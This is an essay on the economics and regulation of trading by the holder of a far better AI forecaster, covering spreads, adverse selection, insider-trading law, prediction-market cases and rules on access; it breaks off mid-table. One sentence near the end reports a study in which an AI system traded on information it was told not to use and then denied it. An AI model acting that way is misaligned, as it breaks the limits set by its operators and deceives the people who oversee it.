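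The two sources of wealth also overlap. Aschenbrenner's fund made its money from a forecast about AI, and one of the investments it kept was a stake in an AI company. A holder that foresaw which companies would succeed could buy shares in them early and then gain as an owner without trading again. A scheme that shared out only trading profits would miss most of that money.

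## Whether other people would keep trading and keep their trust

A holder can profit from trading only while other people keep trading with it. They might stop because trading has become too expensive or because they think the market is rigged. Economists can work out the cost of trading from how dealers set prices, but it is harder to predict whether people will think the market is rigged.

### What a more accurate forecast does to the spread

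In the earlier example of the $90-or-$110 share, informed traders knew the share's value. Real forecasters are sometimes wrong, and Glosten and Milgrom's model also shows how much their accuracy matters. Suppose a contract will be worth either $0 or $100, with even odds. A fraction *m* of traders are informed, and their forecast is right with probability *q*. They buy when the forecast is $100 and sell when it is $0, while everyone else buys or sells at random.

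If the contract is really worth $100, the probability that the next order is a purchase is

*mq* + (1 − *m*)/2

If it is worth $0, informed traders buy only when their forecast is wrong, so the probability is

*m*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *m*)/2

The two expressions add up to 1. Since both values were equally likely to begin with, a dealer who receives a purchase order should now put the chance of $100 at *mq* + (1 − *m*)/2. Competition makes him ask $100 times that, or 50 + 50*m*(2*q* − 1) dollars. By the same reasoning he bids 50 − 50*m*(2*q* − 1), so

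spread = 100*m*(2*q* − 1)

When a fifth of traders are informed and their forecast is right 60% of the time, the spread is $4. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the spread rises to $16 with the same share of informed traders. An uninformed trader loses half the spread on each trade, on average, so her average loss rises from $2 to $8 on a contract worth $50 on average. At 90% accuracy, uninformed traders make 80 of every 100 trades and lose a total of $640, which goes to the informed traders who make the other 20.

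The even odds in this example are the dealer's estimate. A dealer who rented a good forecasting model would start with a more accurate estimate and lose less, so the spread depends on how much better the holder predicts than the dealers do.

### When a market closes

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how one side's better knowledge can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each car is worth 20% more to buyers. Buyers can't tell how good a car is, so they offer $6,000, which is what an average car is worth to them. Owners of cars worth more than $6,000 then refuse to sell. The remaining cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $3,600 to buyers, so buyers lower their offer to $3,600. More owners leave, and the offer keeps falling until nobody sells.

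Insurance can fail in the same way if healthy people leave and premiums rise for everyone who remains. Money and Banking's *Adverse selection* quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation that health insurance that charges everyone the same price has to be compulsory because people could otherwise wait until they were ill to buy it.

A dealer can face the same problem. Suppose that for every 20 informed traders there are 40 savers, who each gain $5 from trading, and 40 farmers, who each gain $12 by getting rid of a risk. With the 60% forecast, trading costs them $2 each and they all stay. With the 90% forecast it costs $8, so the savers leave. Informed traders now make up a third of the market, which raises the cost to about $13.33, and the farmers leave too. The dealer would then ask $90, which is what an informed buyer thinks the contract is worth, so the informed buyer gains nothing from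 trading either.

If the farmers had gained $15 from trading, they would have stayed and lost nearly all of it to the informed traders. So the people who keep trading may be those who most need to, and their staying doesn't show that the market still serves them well.

A single holder could keep the market from collapsing by trading less. If it placed only 11 orders for every 80 from savers and farmers, trading would cost them a little under $5 and they would all stay. Ten competing holders would find this harder, because each would gain by placing a few more orders while the others held back. Competition between holders normally helps uninformed traders, but in this example a single holder has a reason to limit their losses that ten holders lack.

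In *Welfare Cost of Informed Trade*, Glosten (2009) builds a version of the model in which each uninformed trader has her own valuation of the asset and stays out if that valuation lies between the bid and the asking price. The table applies his model to the same $0-or-$100 contract, with uninformed traders' valuations spread evenly from $0 to $100. The dollar figure in each of the last two columns is therefore also the percentage of uninformed traders who stay out.

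| Informed share of people who come to trade | Spread if the forecast is 90% right and nobody can leave | Spread if it is 90% right and people can leave | Spread if it is always right and people can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $16 | $19 | $25 |
| 40% | $32 | $43 | $67 |
| 50% | $40 | $55 | No market |

When informed traders have a perfect forecast, the market closes once they make up half the people who come to it. Raising the asking price reduces the dealer's loss to each informed buyer, but it drives away uninformed customers even faster. If the forecast is imperfect, this market never closes completely. An informed buyer whose forecast is 90% right won't pay more than $90, so a dealer who asks $90 can't lose to her on average, and a few uninformed people will still pay that much.

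Glosten also adds up the lost trades over time. When more traders are informed, the spread starts wider but narrows sooner, because their orders reveal the answer faster. If the news would otherwise stay private for a long time, he calculates that the total loss is greatest when roughly a quarter of traders are informed, and shrinks beyond that. If the news is about to come out anyway, the loss keeps growing almost until the market closes. This adds to the case against very short-term trading. (His informed traders arrive one at a time and trade once, whereas a holder could spread its orders out to hide what it knows.)

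### Why anyone trades with a better forecaster

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that private information can't lead to trade if everyone already owns the investments that suit them, starts from the same beliefs, and knows that the others are rational and know the same about them. Suppose a stranger offers $50 for your share. If her only possible reason is profit, she must think the share is worth more, so you should keep it. She can work out that you would accept only if you had bad news about the share, so she shouldn't want to buy it. If you both reason this way, neither of you can expect to gain from the deal.

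A holder surrounded by such people would earn nothing by trading on its forecasts. To profit, it needs people who have another reason to trade, such as a farmer who wants insurance or a family that needs cash, or people who overrate their own judgement. Glosten shows that his uninformed traders behave exactly like people who trust worthless hints to different degrees. The most confident of them keep trading when the spread is wide, and a better AI might not discourage them at all.

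### What happened when hedge funds could count cars from space

*On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) studies a real case of unequal access to better forecasts. In 2011 the company RS Metrics began selling daily counts of the cars parked outside big American stores, based on satellite images. Anyone may count cars, and Walmart's founder, Sam Walton, used to do it from a plane. But the data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, plus processing costs, and the typical buyers were hedge funds.

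The counts helped predict the quarterly results of the 44 retailers in the study, which ran until 2017. Over the three days around the results, shares in retailers whose car parks had filled up more than usual beat the market by 1.6%. Shares in those whose car parks had emptied did almost 3% worse than the market, after deducting the cost of borrowing the shares to bet on a fall.

Katona and colleagues measured the data's effect on other traders by comparing each retailer with similar-sized competitors that the satellites didn't cover, before and after coverage began. In the weeks before the results, the spread on the covered shares rose by 19% of its average, and the lasting effect of a trade on the price rose by 29%. The increases were largest for smaller, younger and more volatile companies. The formula predicts such increases when some traders' forecasts improve.

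The spread widened by only about 0.6 cents a share, which hardly matters to someone who keeps her shares for years. But the pictures also gave traders a small advantage compared with the AI scenario, since they covered one industry and helped with one kind of forecast.

Small investors kept trading after the satellite data went on sale, but their purchases became a worse guide to companies' results. Before bad results, they bought more of the affected shares than they sold, just when hedge funds were betting on a fall. They couldn't easily copy the hedge funds, because figures on such bets were published only twice a month, and late. Katona and colleagues had to infer which trades came from individuals. In a later test, the usual method for doing this missed about 65% of individuals' trades, although several checks gave similar answers.

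On average, prices didn't reflect the news any sooner after satellite coverage began. They started to only from about the third year, as more funds used such data. *Do Earnings Have Information Content in the Era of Alternative Data?* (Ma, Mergenthaler and Pan, 2026) similarly finds that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising results around the start of coverage. If the pictures had already revealed the news, one might expect a weaker reaction. For the first few years, then, other traders paid more without prices becoming noticeably more informative.

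The satellite companies chose which retailers to cover, so some other difference between covered and uncovered retailers could explain part of the result. This is less likely because the two groups had moved in parallel before coverage began.

### What happens when countries prosecute insiders

Broader evidence on illegal trading comes from *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002), which looked at all 103 countries that had stock markets. By the end of the 1990s, 87 had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. Passing a law made no difference to the cost of equity, the return investors demand for buying a company's shares, but that cost fell significantly after the first prosecution.

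The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000) reports that an early version of the study found a 5% fall in the cost of equity. Bhattacharya and Daouk measured this cost by the average return on each country's main share index, and allowed for differences in liquidity, exchange-rate risk and other laws protecting shareholders. This measure is crude, because if a prosecution encourages people to buy shares, prices jump and the recorded return rises for a while, even though investors now accept a lower return. That would tend to hide the effect, so it can't explain the finding. But a government that starts prosecuting insiders may also be improving its courts and regulators, which could make the effect look larger than it is.

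Other studies have similar findings. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* finds that countries with stricter laws generally have more widely spread share ownership, more liquid markets and more accurate prices. *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness* covers 48 countries between 1980 and 2003 and finds that prices became more informative after a country's first insider trading prosecution, but mainly in developed markets.

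In a follow-up, *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) found that the cost of equity rose when emerging markets banned insider trading but didn't enforce the ban. They suggest that law-abiding insiders stop trading, which leaves the others with less competition and more reason to gather information. If that is right, a few very well-informed traders can do more harm than many slightly informed ones.

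These studies all concern lawbreaking, and probably only some of their findings apply to lawful skill. A dealer loses as much to a trader with a better forecast as to one with stolen information, so the effect on the spread should be similar. But a prosecution also shows investors that the state will punish people who cheat them. A holder who analyses public data isn't cheating anyone, so investors may not react to the holder's success as they would to unpunished crime.

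### Trust and share ownership

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008), in *Trusting the Stock Market*, asked 1,943 Dutch households whether most people can be trusted, and compared the answers with what the households owned. Trusting people were more likely to own shares, by a margin equal to half the average ownership rate. Among shareholders, those who trusted others also held 3.4 percentage points more of their wealth in shares. The results held after accounting for optimism and attitude to risk. Georgarakos and Pasini (2009), in *Trust, Sociability and Stock Market Participation*, also found a sizeable effect of trust across ten European countries.

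Guiso and colleagues calculate how much suspicion it takes to keep someone out of the market. Suppose shares return 12% a year on average and government bonds 5%, roughly the American figures since the Second World War. If an investor thinks there is a probability *p* that a crooked company or broker will take everything, she should stay out when

*p* > (1.12 − 1.05) / 1.12 = 6.25%

Smaller doubts also matter if buying shares takes a fixed amount of time or money, such as the time spent learning about them. Someone who sees a 2% chance of fraud then needs five times as much wealth for investing to be worthwhile.

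On the same figures, an investor would have to lose 6.25% of her money to a holder every year before bonds became the better choice. Someone who buys shares and keeps them would lose far less than that through a wider spread. So if long-term savers left the stock market because of a holder, they would probably be overestimating their losses or objecting to the whole arrangement. Either could happen, but we can't tell how likely it is from the survey, which measured trust in people generally. That trust depends partly on upbringing, and the survey didn't track anyone whose trust had changed. Losing money to someone more skilful may also feel quite different from having it stolen.

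### Suspected insiders in prediction markets

Users of prediction markets have recently had good reason to be suspicious. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used his employer's confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". The bets were on what people had searched for on Google. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he knew the outcomes from internal data.

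The futures regulator, the CFTC (2026), filed a civil complaint about trades on Google's Year in Search list for 2025. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting *Wired*, reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the criminal charges, arguing that he was just gambling.

*DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026) describes the staffer's prosecution as the second known federal criminal case over trades on a prediction market. The case against the soldier Gannon Ken Van Dyke came a month earlier. In September, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reported another case. Israel had indicted two people in February for allegedly using military secrets to bet on its 2025 war with Iran.

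Some suspicions concern AI companies. The blogger Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account later linked to the Google case had also made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would release its Gemini 3.0 model. An AI system that searches for suspicious trades found other accounts that were "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, and at least one of those accounts bet on nothing else. A good record doesn't prove that someone had inside information, since a careful outsider might notice signs of a coming launch.

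That ambiguity would be a problem for a holder. A fund with a far better AI would also win almost every time, and other users would see only an anonymous account that almost never lost. They might mistrust it as much as they would an insider, even if it had broken no law. This mistrust becomes more reasonable as real insiders turn up more often.

It is unclear whether ordinary users have left. Dubach cites the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who says prediction markets need "loads of uninformed investors" to work. But trading on Polymarket and Kalshi grew to more than $6 billion a week by early 2026, when several of these stories were already public. So traders in general did not abandon these markets, at least before the American charges.

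However, total trading is a poor guide to what ordinary users did, because professional trading firms were arriving at the same time and new customers can replace disappointed ones. A better test would be whether people who lost to a suspected insider were more likely to quit than people who lost the same amount to someone else. Polymarket's public records might allow this comparison.

Some users have responded by copying the suspected insiders. Dubach cites one program that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 by following suspicious trades on the fall of Venezuela's president. Small investors in the satellite study couldn't do this because they didn't see the hedge funds' bets in time. If a holder had to trade where everyone could see its orders, copying would move the price sooner and reduce the holder's profit. Outsiders might then have less reason to leave, though anyone who copied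 too late would pay the higher price.

### Insurers that know more than their customers

Insurers have traditionally worried that customers know more about their own health than the insurer does. With enough data and AI, the insurer can be the one who knows more. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) studies an insurer that knows how people's habits relate to a hidden medical weakness, while each customer knows only her own habits. Nobody knows which customers have the weakness.

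Suppose half of all customers live carefully and half of all customers have the weakness. A careful person without it costs the insurer $1,000 a year on average. Careless habits add $1,000 and the weakness adds $3,000. If the weakness is equally common among careful and careless people, careful people cost $2,500 on average and careless people $3,500. But perhaps people look after themselves because illness runs in their families. If 90% of careful people and 10% of careless people have the weakness, careful people cost $3,700 and careless people $2,300. A careful customer could then badly underestimate her risk, and only the insurer would know.

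The insurer gains most when two-thirds of careful people and one-third of careless people have the weakness. Both groups then cost $3,000, so a customer's knowledge of her own habits doesn't help her bargain, and the insurer can sell full cover to everyone at the highest price they will accept. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that the insurer does best by hiding the true pattern in a range of cases, chosen so that sensible customers conclude that the two groups are equally risky on average. In the remaining cases, it reveals the pattern and offers each group a different policy.

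This plan assumes that customers draw the right conclusions from the policies they see. If they instead believe what the insurer tells them, the insurer does best by misleading them, selling a lot of expensive cover to people who are unlikely to need it and little to people who probably will.

Competition from insurers without the technology leaves customers better off and raises the total benefit. Forcing the insurer that has the technology to publish its statistics also helps customers, but reduces the total benefit. Once customers know their risk, the insurer offers the safer group only partial cover, to stop the riskier group from choosing the cheaper policy. Equal access to forecasts can therefore make an insurance market fairer but leave some people with less protection.

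These results are theoretical and depend on the insurer committing in advance to what it will reveal. Brunnermeier and colleagues say that without this commitment, the insurer gains much less if customers reason perfectly.

We can only guess what would happen with a far better AI. Their insurer knows how risks are distributed, but a holder of such an AI might be able to predict which particular customers will fall ill. A customer who knew this would take a very low price as a sign that she didn't need the policy, and a very high one as a sign that she was likely to fall ill. If the forecasts were nearly perfect, there would be little risk left to insure, as in Hirshleifer's example of the two farmers. Customers who didn't realise this might go on buying, and would probably feel cheated when they found out.

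### Governments that rely on a holder's forecasts

A government might come to depend on a holder that also trades on the forecasts it supplies. This is conjecture, but the holder would then have a conflict of interest. Suppose a ministry pays a fund for harvest forecasts and buys grain reserves when a bad harvest looks likely. The fund could buy wheat before sending a forecast of a bad harvest, and the ministry's purchases would then raise the value of the fund's wheat.

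The fund could also exaggerate the risk of a bad harvest. If it held contracts on 10 million bushels, and a gloomier forecast led the ministry to buy enough grain to raise the price by 20 cents, the fund would make $2 million. The ministry would find this hard to detect. Suppose the fund said 50% whenever it believed the chance of a bad harvest was 40%. It would take nearly 100 separate forecasts, or almost a century at one harvest a year, before the error was twice as large as chance typically produces. Forecasts for many districts would provide more evidence each year, but not in proportion to their number, because neighbouring districts have much the same weather.

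A slanted forecast might still be the best one available. If the ministry's own staff would have put the chance at 20%, the fund's 50% would be closer to the truth. The ministry could then be right to keep buying the forecasts even if it suspected the fund of exaggerating. But if it dismissed its own forecasters to save money, it would be less likely to notice if the exaggeration got worse. A second holder could provide a check, though not a very good one if it had bought wheat too.

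Public bodies may also rely on market prices, which a holder could influence without being anyone's adviser. Dubach describes a 2026 study by Anthony Diercks, a Federal Reserve economist, and two co-authors, which found that Kalshi's forecasts of interest rates 150 days ahead were about as accurate as a survey of professional forecasters. The study doesn't commit the Federal Reserve to using these prices. If the Federal Reserve came to rely on them, it would have reason to keep ordinary traders in the market. Without those traders, dealers might leave too, and a holder with enough money could move the price just because it knew the central bank was watching.

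## What rules on access could do

Regulators already try to stop a few people from profiting by learning things early, and economists have measured how well some of the rules work. Most of these rules cover facts that a company or a statistics office has written down and plans to publish. They are harder to apply to the holder of an advanced AI, who may never publish the AI's forecasts or even write them down before the AI trades on them.

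### Telling everyone at the same time

Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) has applied to American companies since October 2000. A company that deliberately gives important unpublished news to analysts, funds or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must publish the news at the same time. If an executive reveals such news by accident, the company must publish it promptly.

The SEC said in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) that a privileged few had been profiting from their access to company insiders "rather than from their skill, acumen, or diligence". It also borrowed Brudney's idea of an advantage that others cannot erode. The second complaint applies to the holder of an AI that far outpredicts everyone else, since nobody could erode its advantage, but the first does not, because that advantage comes from analysis.

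The rule seems to have worked at first. Gintschel and Markov (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, compared the year before the rule with the year after and found that analysts' forecasts and recommendations moved share prices about 30% less. The drop was related to how much news companies had probably been sharing privately before the rule.

Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2004), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that after the rule took effect, small companies lost an average of 17% of their analysts, while big companies gained 7%. Small companies then had to offer investors a higher return. Companies with complicated businesses suffered more, perhaps because such businesses are easier to explain in a long conversation than in a press release. Small companies that had never had analysts saw no significant change, which fits the idea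 that losing analysts caused the harm.

The effect also depended on enforcement. In 2005 a federal judge rejected the SEC's case against the software company Siebel Systems over remarks an executive had made in private meetings. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts' reports moved prices more in the following year, especially when the analyst mentioned a recent meeting with managers. Foreign companies that were exempt from Regulation FD showed no significant change. Leaks seem to have returned to roughly their level before the rule, then faded again once the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. Other research is less favourable to the rule. Studies described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) found that private contact between managers and investors was still associated with unusual trading and price movements after 2000.

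Regulation FD binds only the company whose shares people are trading and those who speak for it, so it doesn't cover a holder that forecasts another company's profits. Even if Congress extended the rule to holders, a holder could comply by keeping its forecast secret and trading on it. In this debate, Fox and colleagues suggest letting companies openly pay analysts to follow them, under contracts lasting several years so that an analyst doesn't lose the job over an unfavorable report. That could still keep some analysts at work in a market that a holder would otherwise drive them out of.

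Official statistics provide a cleaner test of simultaneous release. Until July 2017, British ministers, advisers and officials could see many economic figures 24 hours before publication. About ten people had early access to the national output figures in 2006, and around fifty by 2015. For some statistics, the number passed a hundred. The National Statistician, John Pullinger, ended the practice and gave the damage to public trust as one reason in *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS* (2017).

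*Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) finds that the pound used to start moving in the right direction about 30 minutes before figures on consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production were published. On average, 42% of the total change came before publication. After July 2017, this early movement fell by about 94%, and the reaction at publication grew by 32%. The pound had shown no early movement before the release of two private business surveys that officials didn't see in advance.

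This doesn't prove that officials leaked the figures. But people who had been predicting them from public data could have continued, and it is hard to see why they would all have stopped in the same month. A holder could bring the early movement back without any leak. Regulators who saw the pound move at 6:30 could then no longer tell whether an official had leaked the figures or a model had predicted them.

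The timing of a release matters too. Since March 2020, the Office for National Statistics has published its market-sensitive figures at 7:00 in the morning, before the London stock market opens, instead of at 9:30. Fox and colleagues recommend the same for company news, since an announcement during trading hours mainly benefits whoever reads it fastest.

### Two seconds for sale

Until 2013, Thomson Reuters sold early access to the University of Michigan's survey of American consumers. High-speed traders who paid extra got the result two seconds before other subscribers. *Early peek advantage* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) found that people traded 2,855 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index in the first of those seconds, compared with 87 in an ordinary second. Most of the price change happened within 200 milliseconds.

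Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary investors who traded after the survey's general release lost nothing, because the price already reflected it. After the sale of early access ended, the price took several seconds longer to settle. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, studied individual shares and found that aggressive traders made substantial profits during the two-second head start. Both findings can be right, because the losses fell on those who traded against them during those two seconds.

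New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, called such sales "Insider Trading 2.0" and opened an investigation. Thomson Reuters agreed to stop in July 2013, according to *New York Attorney General Schneiderman Secures Agreement by Thomson Reuters*. Poynter's *Bloomberg deal ends early looks at market-moving consumer survey data* (2014) reports that the university's next distributor, Bloomberg, agreed to a ban on early looks for at least five years from January 2015.

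Fox and colleagues think Schneiderman was wrong. A firm that produces information about other companies may trade on it, sell it privately or publish it, and each use gives the firm a reason to produce more. They see no reason why selling it to a few traders and then publishing it is worse than doing either alone, unless the firm misleads the public. This argument would also justify a holder selling its forecasts to ten funds on Monday and publishing them on Friday.

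A longer head start can also lead prices to reflect more of the information traders have. The SEC once sent companies' filings to a small group of investors before the public, with a head start that varied at random. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn*, by Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, found that prices took minutes, not seconds, to reflect the contents, and that they reflected more when the head start was longer. A rule could make use of this by letting holders of a forecast trade on it for a week, say, and then requiring them to publish it.

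### Public forecasts

Governments have paid for weather forecasts for well over a century, and the best ones have recently become much easier to get. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund, used to charge for much of its data. According to its *Open Data Roadmap*, ECMWF dropped the charge for its entire real-time catalogue on 1 October 2025, though users may still pay for delivery. ECMWF announced that the change covers both its physics-based and AI forecasts at full resolution. Its *Open Data Transition* reports that downloads from its free portal rose from about 100 million files in June 2025 to 200 million that November. The volume of data rose by only 55%, and neither number shows whether the new downloads went to people who lacked access before.

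A trial in 250 Indian villages gives better evidence that public forecasts change what people do. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) gave some of the villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start. The research network J-PAL says the forecast comes about 40 days ahead and would have been right in about 73% of the past fifty years. Farmers who learned that the rain would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who learned it would come earlier spent more on their crops. IGC's *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* concludes that the forecasts led to better investment decisions. Hirshleifer found that foreknowledge benefits everyone when people can change what they produce, as these farmers could.

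In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers, four weeks ahead, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025) at the University of Chicago. Open data alone wouldn't have been enough. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that developers usually train AI weather models to reduce average errors across the globe, rather than to predict when the rains will reach a particular district. The forecasting team had to test models on the timing farmers ask about, blend the two it chose, and turn the results into local probabilities.

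A public AI forecaster for harvests, prices and elections would need the same sort of work, plus a model close to the best and enough computing power to run it. It would also have to publish on a fixed timetable and bar officials from seeing forecasts early, or it would repeat the British problem. Someone would have to choose the questions, and traders would lobby over the choice.

A public forecaster that is nearly as accurate as a holder might still leave the holder with much of its advantage. Suppose market prices match the public forecast, and the holder's Brier score is better by 0.01. The holder's estimate then typically differs from the price by 10 cents on a one-dollar contract (the square root of 0.01). If the public forecaster improves enough to close three-quarters of the difference in scores, the typical price gap is still 5 cents, so the holder keeps half of its advantage per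 contract.

Weather is also unusual because it doesn't react to forecasts. If a trusted public system announced that a bank would probably fail, depositors would withdraw their money, which might cause the bank to fail. A public forecaster would have to keep some forecasts secret, and its staff would then hold valuable inside information.

### Access on equal terms

A government could require holders to sell their forecasts to anyone who pays, rather than produce forecasts itself. US stock exchanges have a similar duty to sell data about prices and trades on terms that are fair and don't discriminate unreasonably. They also may not send the data to premium customers before they send it to the public feed. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange paid $5 million to settle SEC charges that it had given some customers a head start of between milliseconds and several seconds. Regulators could check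 for this by comparing when the exchange sent the same data to each. With a holder, they would also have to check that customers got forecasts as good as those its own traders got.

The price is a bigger difficulty. Take the earlier share that people expect to be worth $100, where a single holder made $5,000 and ten competing holders made about $287 each. If the single holder sells its forecast to nine other traders, its trading profit falls by about $4,713. It would have to charge each customer about $524 to make up the loss, but no customer could earn more than about $287 from the forecast. A holder free to set the price would choose one that no trader would pay, and could still truthfully say that the forecast was for sale. So a duty to sell does little unless a regulator also sets the price, which requires estimating what the system cost to build and how likely it was to fail.

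Customers who don't trade are easier to serve. A shipping firm might pay $524 for the same forecast because it can reroute a vessel. The holder could forbid these customers to trade on the forecast or pass it on, but the ban would be hard to enforce against thousands of them.

A duty to serve everyone also conflicts with limits on misuse. AI companies restrict their most capable models partly because a system that can plan a harvest might also help someone attack a power grid. Companies could avoid much of this conflict by selling answers to forecasting questions instead of general access to the model. But some forecasts are themselves dangerous, such as which of a city's water plants would take longest to repair. A company would need to be able to refuse those questions, but it could then call any profitable question dangerous and keep the answer for itself. A simple remedy would be to forbid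 the company from trading on any forecast it refuses to sell.

### Limits on trading by holders and their staff

AI companies' current rules mostly concern their own employees. OpenAI bars staff from prediction-market trades where inside knowledge gives them an unfair advantage, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026). Anthropic was considering a rule that, once it goes public, all employees could sell company shares only through plans fixed in advance. That rule would not cover an employee's bets on Kalshi about the date of a model release. The gun maker Smith & Wesson has a stricter rule than OpenAI's and forbids staff to hold any prediction-market position connected with the company, whatever they know.

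Regulators also tightened their approach to prediction markets in 2026. The futures regulator used the "Eddie Murphy Rule" for the first time in the case of the soldier accused of betting on the operation against Venezuela's president. The rule, which forbids government employees to trade futures and similar contracts on confidential government information, is named after the star of *Trading Places*, a film in which two brokers try to get rich from a stolen official report on the orange harvest. Polymarket tightened its monitoring within a week of the charges. In January 2026, Congressman Ritchie Torres introduced a bill that would bar federal officials from trading contracts on government decisions they may learn about through their work.

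All these rules protect an organisation's secrets from its own people, but they don't stop the organisation itself from trading on them. If an agriculture department's AI predicted a ruined orange harvest, the Eddie Murphy Rule would stop an official from buying orange juice futures, but the government could still stockpile juice.

Firms that both advise clients and trade use information barriers, which keep one department's secrets from another. US brokers and investment advisers must have reasonable policies to prevent misuse of confidential information, and the SEC can punish them for weak policies even if nobody has traded on that information. Michael and colleagues suggest extending the barriers to AI by separating data by team, limiting which models can reach it, and keeping records of what the models produce. Written instructions may not be enough. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023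 British study in which an AI system traded on information it had been told not to use, and then denied doing so.

An AI company that rented out its model and also traded would need a barrier to keep its traders from seeing customers' questions, which reveal the customers' plans. The barrier would protect the customers, but the traders could still run the same model on public data.

To stop that, a legislature would have to ban the company from trading for its own profit, as the Volcker Rule does with American banks. The rule still lets banks trade to serve customers or to hedge, and a hedge is often hard to tell from a bet. A 2018 study by Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou found that corporate bonds became harder to sell in times of stress after the rule came in, because the banks it covered did less dealing. Such a ban would be harder to apply to a grain merchant, which has to buy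 wheat anyway, than to an AI company with no other reason to trade.

A milder limit would restrict only holders' short-term trades. Since 1934, directors and senior officers of American companies have had to hand over any profit they make by buying and selling their company's shares within six months. Critics call this rule ineffective because an insider can wait. Fox and colleagues reply that waiting is risky because other events will move the price, so insiders still have a reason to trade, but only on news with a long-lasting effect. A similar rule for holders would remove most of the profit from predicting next week's crop report but leave the profit from predicting a copper shortage five years ahead.

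### When a forecast counts as inside information in Europe

European insider trading law doesn't require a breach of duty. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, inside information is precise, unpublished information that would probably affect a price significantly if published, and people who have it generally may not trade on it. Read literally, this definition could cover an analyst's own conclusions. Fox and colleagues note that the previous directive, from 2003, dealt with this problem by stating that research based on public data isn't inside information.

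Recital 28 of the 2014 regulation is more guarded. It says that such research isn't inside information "per se", but may become so if the market routinely expects its publication and the publication helps to set prices, or if a recognised commentator or institution gives views in it that may influence prices. Anyone who trades before such research comes out therefore has to consider whether the trade is legal.

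The law could already cover some holders. Suppose one publishes a wheat forecast on the first of every month, and traders wait for it as they wait for official crop reports. If the holder buys wheat futures in Paris on the 30th, it may be dealing on inside information, even though it worked out the forecast from public satellite pictures. For commodity contracts, the regulation covers only information that people can reasonably expect to be disclosed, or that a law, contract or custom requires someone to disclose. This condition helps holders that keep their forecasts secret.

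A holder that has never published anything could therefore argue that nobody was expecting its forecast. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but don't create duties by themselves, so a judge might also read the exception narrowly. The provision gives a holder a reason to keep its forecasts private, since publishing regularly could make its trades illegal. A legislature that wanted more forecasts published could avoid this by letting holders trade for a short period before publishing, provided they announced that they did so.

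### Slower markets

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges stop trading continuously. On most exchanges, a computer handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news breaks, a dealer tries to withdraw an outdated offer while other fast firms try to accept it. If the dealer is one of ten equally fast firms, it loses that race nine times out of ten, although all ten saw the same public news. Dealers widen the spread to cover these losses.

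Budish and his co-authors measured such races between Chicago futures on the S&P 500 and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The typical chance to profit from a difference between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, after firms had spent heavily to become faster, but it was still worth about as much.

They propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carrying them all out together at one price. A dealer who is a ten-thousandth of a second slower than a rival is then at a disadvantage only if news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction. Even then, firms that want the dealer's outdated offer have to outbid one another, so the dealer gets a fair price. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until it changed to continuous trading in 2020. A later study by Budish, Matteo Aquilina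 and Peter O'Neill used data from continuous trading on the London Stock Exchange to estimate that ending races for outdated offers would cut the cost of liquidity there by 17%. The study did not test this in a market that had made the change.

Batch auctions work against an AI's lead only if that lead is shorter than the interval between auctions. If auctions ran every tenth of a second, a model that understood a central bank's statement half a second before any other model could still trade in about five auctions before the others caught up. A forecast three months ahead would give its owner roughly 15 million auctions in which to buy.

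### One crop failure under five rules

Suppose it is early May and wheat for delivery in September costs $6 a bushel. A holder foresees that heat will ruin the August harvest in a large exporting country, and that the price will reach $8 when everyone can see the damage. With no special rule, it buys futures on 50 million bushels, which pushes the price steadily up to $7. It pays $6.50 on average and makes $75 million.

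The people who sold to it lose that money, but its buying also acts as a warning. Farmers in Australia and Argentina are still sowing wheat in May and June, and they will sow more at $7. The table shows what each rule would change if the holder obeyed it.

| Rule | Who gains | Who loses | What regulators must detect | How a holder evades it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Southern farmers and importers, who see almost $8 in May | The holder; millers who haven't yet bought | That the forecast existed, and when | Let the AI trade without recording a forecast |
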